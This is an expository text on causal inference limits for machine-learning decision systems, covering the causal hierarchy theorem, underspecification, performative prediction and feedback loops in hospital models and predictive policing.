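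In the records, 74 percent of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not, so the drug looks effective. But if everyone were given the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. About 90 percent of the patients who survived without the drug would have died if they had taken it. The doctors were choosing well which patients to treat, and a system that learned from their records to recommend the drug to everyone would do great harm.

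Complete knowledge of a higher layer settles the layers below it. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains, observing a system is the same as intervening on it without setting anything. But knowledge of a lower layer does not generally settle the layers above it, even when it comes from an experiment. Suppose a perfect randomised trial finds that half of patients recover with the treatment and half recover without it. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The treatment might make no difference to anyone, so a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. Or it might cure half of the patients and kill the other half, so the same patient would have lived without it.

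### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues generalized these examples in the causal hierarchy theorem. They say a higher layer collapses to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that matches the true one on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If doing collapsed to seeing, for example, anyone with enough records could work out the effect of every action. The theorem is that for almost every structural causal model, no such collapse occurs.

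Whatever the true model is, some rival model produces the same observational records but predicts different effects of actions. If the variables in the true model depend on each other, one can build a rival in which a single hidden variable affects all of them and they don't affect each other. Model B is such a rival to model A.

Even when an action and an outcome are uncorrelated in the records, a causal model in which the action affects the outcome can fit those records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common types of patient. Two types always recover, one never does, and one recovers only with treatment. Doctors happen to treat one of the types that always recover and the type that never does. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones, so the treatment looks useless. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate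 from 50 to 75 percent, because the patients who need the treatment would get it.

The word "almost" is needed for the step from doing to imagining because exceptions exist, but they have measure zero. If someone drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Similarly, a dart with an infinitely fine point has zero chance of hitting a line with no width on a board, even though the line contains infinitely many points that the dart could hit.

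There are exceptions. If a coin sets X and Y always copies X exactly, experiments can answer every question about what would have happened in individual cases, but if Y copies X only 99.9 percent of the time, some of those questions remain unanswered. Real systems are not drawn at random, and an engineer may have good reason to believe that a particular device is deterministic. That belief would be an additional assumption, which the engineer would have to defend.

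### Why a larger network does not escape

Neural networks can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically whether this lets a large enough network find the true causal model by itself. It defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose chance terms are random numbers between 0 and 1. The paper proves that for every structural causal model of the kind it considers, some neural causal model matches it exactly on all three layers, so a network of this type can represent the true causal model.

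But they also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. For all but a measure-zero set of true models, a network can match the true model's observational data and still give different answers about the effects of actions or about what would have happened otherwise. Many networks fit the data equally well but disagree about interventions, and training on that data gives no reason to pick the right one. A network could be right by luck, but its fit to the data would not show this.

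Unlike neural causal models, the networks behind most risk scores have no separate equation for the decision, so a reviewer has no equation to replace with do(D = 1). If the reviewer changes the input for "treated" from 0 to 1, the output is still the model's estimate for patients whom doctors chose to treat.

### What a causal diagram adds

A justified causal diagram can remove the obstacle by ruling out rival models. Xia and colleagues build networks that follow a given diagram. Each variable has its own small network, whose only inputs are chance terms and the variable's direct causes in the diagram. Variables that share a hidden cause also share a chance term.

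Their algorithm then decides whether an effect is identifiable from the diagram and the data. It trains two copies of the model on the same records. Both must fit the records, but one also tries to make the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. For a yes-or-no outcome, they minimise:

Maximising copy: −log P(data) − λ log P(y | do(x))
Minimising copy: −log P(data) − λ log(1 − P(y | do(x)))

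The weight λ falls from 1 to 0.001 during training, so that fitting the records matters most by the end. If the copies finish with the same answer, the effect is identifiable and the algorithm returns that answer. If they finish far apart, more than one answer is consistent with the records. Xia and colleagues proved that this procedure is always correct given unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, they have to choose how small a gap counts as zero.

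They tested it on eight diagrams, four with an identifiable effect and four without. In the identifiable cases, the gap between the copies slowly shrank towards zero. In the others, it grew quickly and stayed large. They also fitted an ordinary generative model and treated its P(y | x) as P(y | do(x)). With more data, this model fitted the records better, but it got the effect right only for the one diagram where the two quantities are equal.

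In the hospital example, the same records give different results depending on the diagram. If the diagram contains only the arrow X → Y, both copies will give 0.8 as the recovery rate when everyone is treated. If it also allows a hidden common cause of X and Y, the copies can give values as far apart as 0.4 and 0.9, so the effect is not identifiable. The algorithm can work out what follows from a diagram but cannot check whether the diagram is right. If model B is true and somebody leaves out the hidden cause, the algorithm will therefore return 0.8 without any warning.

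Data can rule out some diagrams, but often several fit equally well. Suppose a college records how far students live from campus, how often they attend and what grades they get, and that there are no hidden common causes. Consider these diagrams:

distance → attendance → grades
distance ← attendance ← grades
distance ← attendance → grades

These diagrams all imply that distance and grades are unrelated among students with the same attendance, and none implies any other independence, so they all fit the college's records equally well. Yet only the diagram with arrows from distance to attendance to grades suggests that a college could improve grades by housing students closer to campus. A reader could use common sense to reject some of the diagrams, since attendance is unlikely to determine where students live, but that knowledge does not come from the records.

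The diagram distance → attendance ← grades is different because it implies that distance and grades are unrelated across all students but usually become related among students with the same attendance. Causal discovery programs search data for such differences. They often also assume faithfulness, which means that two variables look independent because the diagram lacks a connection between them, not because two effects cancel out. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that researchers can often recover parts of a diagram by making assumptions like this. However, the programs often disagree with each other on real data, as a later section describes.

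### Experiments and several environments

Randomised data remove the obstacle more directly. If the hospital in the opening example treated 100 patients chosen at random, about 80 would recover under model A and about 50 under model B. Chance would typically change either number by only four or five patients, so even this small trial could distinguish the two models, which a million ordinary records could not do.

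Another possibility is to compare several environments, such as hospitals with different practices, because a causal relationship should stay the same when other things change. Such a comparison can distinguish the two models if, for example, doctors at another hospital base treatment on the hidden trait for half of their patients and on a coin toss for the rest. Under model A, 80 percent of treated patients still recover. Under model B, only three quarters of treated patients now have the trait, so their recovery rate falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

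The comparison works only because the hospitals differ in the right way. If the other hospital had more patients with the trait, and its doctors again treated exactly those patients, 80 percent of treated patients would recover under both models. A reviewer who saw the same rate at both hospitals might conclude that the treatment works, even though model B would still be possible.

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for models that compress a patient's record into a short summary. Researchers sometimes check whether patients with the same summary have the same outcomes at every hospital, and take agreement as evidence that the model has captured shared biology. The paper shows that agreement does not establish this, and that disagreement refutes it only under further assumptions, including that patients with the same summary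 are equally ill at every hospital. In the paper's worked example, outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points between hospitals even though the biology is identical, because the summary omits information about how ill patients are and the hospitals treat different mixes of patients.

Their results suggest that the comparison can show whether the biology is shared if every hospital runs the same test on every patient and the result captures everything about the patient's condition that matters for the outcome. Ordinary records don't meet the first condition because doctors choose whom to test. When that choice depends on what they expect to find, nobody can work out from the records what the untested patients' results would have been. The pneumonia data have this problem where zeros were entered for missing kidney tests.

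### Equal test scores, different models

Accuracy scores are weak evidence about the trained model itself, as well as about patients or students. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. These models can rely on different features, and the score does not show which features a particular model uses.

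When a training process is underspecified, a model can fit the data equally well using different features, and arbitrary details of training determine which ones it uses. One such detail is the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. The asthma problem is different because using asthma made predictions on the pneumonia records more accurate, so training any model for maximum accuracy tends to make it use asthma.

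D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Larger networks first trained on a much bigger image collection were more accurate, but their accuracy also varied more on altered images. Changing the contrast, for example, raised the standard deviation from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

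In another experiment, closer to a decision system, researchers trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The models differed in their random seeds and in one component of the network. Their scores were close, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that rewards finding real cases without raising many false alarms. The researchers then changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing the injury. These details mainly reflect how a hospital runs, although kidney function varies somewhat over the day.

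After the changes, the models performed worse and their scores spread further apart. Of two models that differed only in their random seeds, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and the decisions that flipped in each model were mostly for different patients or times. The original scores would have given a hospital no reason to prefer either model, even though one depended much more on staff routines. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day was as accurate as the others, so the dependence was avoidable.

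Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for such differences deliberately instead of relying on random seeds. They trained several models together on the same data and penalised them for responding to the same small changes in the input. They also penalised reliance on changes that would never occur in natural images. When the task was to answer questions about photographs, three of the resulting models gave the same answers on most training and validation examples while relying on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. They dispute earlier suggestions that such accuracy is a reliable guide.

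Accuracy is still somewhat informative. Across the 30 larger image networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy had a moderate rank correlation of 0.47 with accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual settings. But that correlation is a weak basis for trusting any one network.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same problem in a newer model, a speech recognition system built on a language model and adapted using six random seeds. The error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings from the original source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied public collection. The seed that did best on the original source did worst on Common Voice.

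The seed also affected how fairly the system treated different speakers. In a balanced comparison, it accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, compared with 8.3 percent for the degree of audio compression. For age and gender, compression mattered more. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's influence but did not eliminate it. The study covers one family of models in English, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

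### What is impossible and what is only hard

Nobody can determine the effect of an action from passive records without assumptions about what produced them. More data, a better learning method or a larger network would not change this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit that gives a minimum error rate. If two models fit all the observations but disagree about some interventions, a learner given only the observations has to give the same answers whichever model is true. Under at least one of the models, those answers will be wrong, on average, for at least half of the interventions on which the two disagree.

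This impossibility applies only when the records are collected passively. A bank that approves a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject is running an experiment, and its records can then show how such applicants repay. A language model's training text includes reports of randomised trials, so it contains some information about the effects of actions, though that information is only as reliable as the reports. A later section covers a theorem that agents which adapt well to many changes must have learned a causal model. That theorem does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because it assumes good performance under interventions, which passive records cannot demonstrate.

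The impossibility also holds only if we leave open which hidden causes might exist. If a college can justify the three standard assumptions, it can calculate the effect of advising from its records. But it has to justify assuming no unmeasured confounding with something other than those records, such as knowledge of how advisers choose students. The limit also applies only to questions about the effects of actions. If a hospital wants to forecast how many patients will die next month under its current practices, accuracy on recent records is the right evidence.

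Some questions that seem impossible to answer only require more data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, case counts can be used to estimate only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A growth rate of 0.2 per day is compatible with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days, and also with β = 1.2 and D = 1 day. About 30 percent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case, compared with about 1.5 percent in the second. Later case counts will distinguish between these forecasts, and doctors can measure how long patients remain infectious without waiting for the peak.

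It is also hard to find out what a trained network depends on, but the hierarchy theorem does not rule it out, because a reviewer can change the network's inputs and run it again. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits in which ink colour varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on images held back from training. When the researchers edited single digits so that colour and shape no longer matched, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes in 26 percent of cases, the same rate as labels based on colour alone.

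Khanzadeh and colleagues then used a procedure that starts with a list of possible accounts of what a network responds to. It repeatedly chooses an edit on which the remaining accounts disagree, observes the network's output and discards the accounts that were wrong. After an average of 13.6 edits per image, all the remaining accounts agreed about every permitted edit. They are correct about those edits if the true account was on the list, but if it was not, the result can be wrong without any sign of error. The researchers showed this with networks that bypassed a component assumed by every listed account. Twenty further random edits exposed only 69 percent of the faulty results.

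Even knowing everything a kidney injury model responds to would not show whether patients do better when doctors act on its warnings.

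## What happens when a system's decisions change the outcomes it learns from

When a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it changes the outcomes in its own records. Some patients recover because a nurse came early, and others die because the hospital withheld a treatment. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the new version learns from outcomes that the old version helped to produce. A reviewer who ignores this can mistake a recovery for a false alarm, or count a death as a correct prediction when the prediction led the hospital to withhold treatment.

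### How deployment changes the data

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the process with a hypothetical model that estimates who will survive severe lung failure. A hospital uses it to decide who gets ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

1. Using records from 2015 to 2020, the model predicts that a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant has a 9 percent chance of survival.
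2. The hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone with less than a 10 percent chance, so this patient goes without it.
3. The patient dies.
4. The hospital records the death, along with the deaths of other transplant patients it turned away between 2020 and 2025.
5. The hospital retrains the model on these records, and the new version predicts a 0 percent chance.

The new records cannot show whether ECMO would have saved any of these patients, because none of them received it. This violates the positivity assumption, and here the model itself caused the violation. If ECMO improves, the hospital will not find out that transplant patients could now benefit.

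The loop can also hide a model's success. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 100 hospital ward patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases. The records then show 20 cases among 100 alarms, so the share of correct alarms seems to have dropped from 40 to 20 percent, although the model is as good as ever at finding patients in danger. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will put such patients' risk at 20 percent. With an alarm threshold of 30 percent, it would no longer raise alarms for them, so they would not get the extra treatment and their risk would return to 40 percent.

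Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. As staff in the simulation acted on more alarms and prevented more harm, the model's measured AUC fell sharply, even though its real ability to predict had not changed. They propose a correction. Let A be an alarm, D the bad outcome, and CE the change in the overall rate of D that the model causes. The share of alarms that would have been correct without the model is:

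P(D without the model | A) = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the invented ward, the model prevents 20 cases among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02. The corrected value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which is right. But the hospital has to estimate CE from the effect of the treatment, which means assuming there is no unmeasured confounding, and that cannot be tested. The correction also assumes that the model influences staff only through its alarms.

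Such loops occur outside medicine too. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of the German public employment service. If a model predicts that someone will be unemployed for a long time, the service is more likely to send that person on a training programme. If the training works, the person finds a job sooner and the prediction looks wrong.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines outcome performativity as a situation in which the outcome depends causally on both a person's features and the prediction made about them. It also cites earlier work showing that a model raises more false alarms when people rely too heavily on its predictions and it later trains on the same cases. This can happen even if treatment doesn't change. For example, if doctors accept a model's wrong diagnosis and record it, the next version learns it as correct.

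### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

A model can harm patients and still predict well after deployment, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves. A hospital that looks for harm by checking whether the model still predicts well can therefore miss it.

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have the most time to benefit. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the people it helps most.

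To see what happens to the accuracy score, suppose the centre has 500 patients with each kind of tumour and treats only those with a predicted chance of survival above 50 percent.

| | Fast-growing tumours: survivors | Slow-growing tumours: survivors | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 200 (40%) | 350 (70%) | 550 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 100 (20%) | 350 (70%) | 450 |

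When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors to whom the model gave the better outlook, and specificity is the share of those who died to whom it gave the worse one:

AUC before = ½ (350/550 + 300/450) ≈ 0.65
AUC after = ½ (350/450 + 400/550) ≈ 0.75

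The AUC rises by 0.10 while 100 more patients die. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre's decision widened the gap between the two groups. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, as the original example assumes, the centre could have treated only the fast-growing ones and halved the number of treatments without any additional deaths.

The formal definitions follow the same lines. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for patients with feature x, and λ the threshold. The new policy π_f treats a patient if f(x) > λ, and π_0 is the policy before deployment. A model with its threshold is self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall:

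AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π_0)

When Y = 1 is a good outcome such as survival, the model is harmful for group x if that group does worse under the new policy:

P_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < P_0(Y = 1 | X = x)

The main result applies when the old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy depends on a single two-valued feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. In particular, if a hospital takes a helpful treatment away from patients with a poor outlook, the AUC always rises, no matter how accurate the model was on the old records.

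Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on the old policy and on what the model predicts:

| What the model predicts, and who gets treated | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
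| A bad outcome; patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In each case, the outcomes of only one group change, and the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens. An effective new treatment for high-risk patients will narrow the gap, so the AUC falls. If a hospital withdrew the model because of this fall, it would be ending a beneficial policy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments, in which harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. The conditions are narrow, though, because real models use many features and doctors have rarely treated everyone or no one. The table also assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The researchers who devised it recommend it for checking whether a model already in use did harm, not for approving new ones. For approval, they prefer a trial that gives only some caregivers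 access to the model, which a later section covers.

### What calibration adds

A model is calibrated if, among people it gives a probability α, a share α go on to have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That was right before deployment, but only 20 percent survive afterwards, so a calibration check would reveal a large change that the AUC did not show.

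A reviewer could not tell from the calibration check whether the model had done good or harm. If a new policy had raised survival from 40 to 60 percent, the gap between predicted and observed survival would be just as large, and a summary score that averages the sizes of such gaps would be the same. The direction of the gap is more informative because it shows that survival fell. But survival could also have fallen because patients arrived sicker than before, and the check cannot separate that cause from the loss of radiotherapy.

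Good calibration after deployment isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, acting on it did not change the predicted outcome in any group. The proof is short. Write μ_0(x) and μ_f(x) for the rate of the outcome in group x before and after. Calibration at both times means that both rates equal f(x), so their difference is zero. But that difference is also the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment:

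μ_f(x) − μ_0(x) = [π_f(x) − π_0(x)] × [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)]

For each group, then, either the treatment did not change or it had no effect on the outcome. Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to what van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70 percent and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have been spared the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy.

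A hospital could also respond to the gap by retraining the model. The new version would predict 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75. The hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy from patients with these tumours, and its new records would be consistent with the prediction.

### Where repeated retraining leads

The retrained radiotherapy model has reached what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a stable point. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution under the intervention do(model = θ). Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's error on a record Z. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a smaller average error on the data that θ_PS itself brings about:

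θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. An optimal model, by contrast, has the smallest error when each candidate is judged on the data that it would bring about:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same formulas fit a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. Suppose that half of the borrowers belong to a riskier group, in which 70 percent would default without a model, and that each percentage point the model predicts above 50 adds 0.2 points to the group's default rate. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. The first version of the model predicts 70 percent, the bank raises interest, and 74 percent default. The next version predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. The predictions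 approach 75 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. If the safer group's default rate starts at 30 percent, and each point the model predicts below 50 subtracts 0.2 points, the rate there settles at 25 percent.

The optimal model, meaning the one with the smallest prediction error, would predict a default rate of 83.3 percent for the riskier group, although only 76.7 percent would default. This overstatement gives a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes default rates towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict, but the lower error does not help the borrowers.

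Retraining is certain to reach a unique stable point under three conditions. The data must not change too much when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The error function must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ (strong convexity), and its slope must change at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change (smoothness). Retraining then converges if:

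ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the distance shrinks by a factor of five each time, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2.

Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least one half, the treatment always works, and untreated patients always deteriorate. If the model predicts no risk, doctors treat nobody and everyone deteriorates. The next version, trained on those outcomes, predicts certain deterioration, so doctors treat everyone and nobody deteriorates. The predictions then alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, also warns that convergence is not guaranteed without all three conditions. The conditions can fail in practice because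 decision thresholds cause sudden jumps in treatment, and the error of a deep network is not strongly convex in its weights.

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how fast the error can change with the data, but this distance is not always small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges whenever ε < γ/β, but when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the only stable model has the greatest possible error on the data that results from its use.

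Choosing a model for its low error would not protect patients either. Suppose the radiotherapy centre's threshold were 30 percent instead of 50. A model that predicts 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours would be stable, because the centre would treat those patients and 40 percent would survive. A model that predicts 20 percent would also be stable, because the centre would withhold treatment and 20 percent would survive. The average squared error for these patients is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. If the centre chose the stable model with the lower error, 100 out of 500 patients would survive instead of 200.

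### Police patrols as an urn

Decisions can also distort the records without changing the outcome itself. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. It forecast crime in small areas of a city using a model adapted from one for earthquake aftershocks. Police find some crimes only because they are present, so a forecast that sends officers to an area increases the crime recorded there.

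*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer discovers crime at its true rate, so the model leaves out any prejudice in how police behave once they arrive.

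If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly, but in the urn model the long-run share of patrols in area A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Early discoveries determine which area looks worse, and later patrols never correct the mistake.

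If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

When B has half of the balls, this chance is 52.4 percent, and when B has 90 percent of them, it is 90.8 percent. The chance is always higher than B's current share, so B's share keeps growing, and in the long run all patrols go to B. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, B would get only 52.4 percent of them.

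Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because residents report them regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes get equal weight in the same example, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6 percent, only about one point too high. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues doubt this, and in their simulations with PredPol itself, including reported crimes did not remove the problem.

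Their simulations used data from Oakland, where allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug crime would have sent 56.7 percent of officers to the busier of two areas. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it sent every officer to that area. The researchers correct for this by discarding a larger share of the records from areas that police visit more. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in A, the system drops 90 percent of the crimes discovered there and 10 percent of those discovered in B. The fraction of crime that remains in the data is then the same for A (0.9 × 0.1) and B (0.1 × 0.9). With this change, both the urn model and PredPol appeared to settle around the right proportions, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

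Discarding records at the right rate corrects for where police look, but not for what they record. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which covers policing in the UK, lists both problems and calls arrests a poor proxy for offending. If officers in one area make arrests for conduct that they ignore in another, the remaining records will still misrepresent how offending differs between the two areas.

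It is also hard to predict who will be policed more heavily. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that feedback concentrated police in simulations of Baltimore, too. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of these simulations, but this varied with the type of crime and the algorithm. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than sending officers to past hotspots, but it amplified bias faster in most scenarios. A system could therefore look better than the alternative in a short test and do worse over several years.

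### Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence for these loops comes from theory and simulation. One of the few studies of a deployed system examines CHARTwatch, which has warned staff about deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) used staff surveys and patient charts to follow 100 consecutive alerts and estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with.

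The researchers then simulated retraining. In the scenario closest to CHARTwatch, where an alert saves the patient about 10 percent of the time, they estimated that the loop would change AUC by less than 2 percent at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. They also found that leaving out patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may help. This excludes patients whom the alert saved, but also patients whose alerts were false alarms, so a hospital that did it routinely could end up with a model that overstates risk.

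Other simulations suggest larger effects. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports a study using 130,000 critical care admissions, in which a model predicting death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining. The two results are compatible because the damage depends on how often staff follow the model and how well the treatment works. CHARTwatch's alerts seem to change few outcomes, which limits both the distortion and the benefit.

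Hospitals often don't collect the information needed to tell how common this problem is. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that most studies of sepsis models in use did not report how well the models performed after deployment. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported a marked decline. A decline could mean that a model was failing or that staff were preventing sepsis, and reviewers can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, another systematic review, suggests that many models in use have no plan for being updated.

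### What a review of one version says about the next

A review of a system that keeps learning can go out of date with the next update. Suppose the radiotherapy centre uses the 30 percent threshold and retrains on its latest 50 patients with fast-growing tumours. The version under review predicts 40 percent survival, so the centre treats all of these patients, and the reviewer rightly finds no harm. Even if true survival stays at 40 percent, there is about a 10 percent chance that 15 or fewer of the next 50 patients survive. The new version would predict 30 percent or less, and the centre would stop treating such patients. Survival would fall to 20 percent, and each later update would have only about a 3 percent chance of restoring treatment. After seven updates, each on 50 new patients, the chance that treatment has stopped at least once is about one half.

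This can happen without any change in the patients, the software or the threshold. The reviewer's finding was true of the version under review, but it did not show how close the system was to a harmful version.

A reviewer's findings about the dependences a network has learned apply to one set of weights, and retraining can change those dependences even when accuracy stays the same. A finding about the world, such as the effect of radiotherapy on fast-growing tumours, remains useful as long as the treatment and the patients stay similar. A reviewer can also examine the update procedure, which may stay fixed while the weights change. The reviewer would ask which records the organisation will use for updates, whether those records show who received an action because of the model, and how far an update may shift decisions before someone has to approve it.

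*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work in which retraining on all past data led to different patterns of fairness and stability than retraining on only the latest batch. It also warns that repeating an audit can mislead, because some procedures for comparing versions produce more definite conclusions but also more errors. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that models that continue to learn need continued monitoring as well as approval before use, because regulators have traditionally assumed a fixed product (a later section covers the legal rules). But monitoring predictive accuracy alone would have missed the harm in the radiotherapy example, so an organisation also has to track who receives treatment and what happens to them.

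Whether a reviewer can foresee the consequences of continued learning depends on what they know. A doctor who knew that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy could have predicted the harm before deployment, but nobody could have done so from the centre's records alone, because every patient in them had received the treatment. In performative prediction terms, the centre had data from D(θ) only for the policy it had already used.

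Chance also limits what a reviewer can predict. In the urn with equal crime rates, even someone who knew the rates and the whole algorithm could calculate only how likely each split of patrols was, not which area would end up with more. A reviewer can simulate such a process many times and find that it tends to drift, which is reason enough to object to it. But the simulation will include only the causes that somebody put into it. For example, a simulation of the ECMO policy based on records from 2015 to 2020 would not include a later improvement in the machines.

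## Readable models and feature scores as ways to review a system

The pneumonia project gave up some accuracy for a model that its researchers could read and correct. Researchers have since tried to avoid that loss in two ways. Some build readable models that are as accurate as opaque ones. Others keep the opaque model and explain its output afterwards, usually with a score for each input. Both approaches can reveal dependences a model has learned, but neither tests whether those dependences match causes in the world. For example, they could show that a model links asthma to a lower risk of death, but not whether asthma or intensive care protected the patients.

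### Additive models

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{i<j} f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies, and g converts the probability of death p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each f_j is a curve that shows how much one input, such as age, raises or lowers the log odds. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of inputs, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms.

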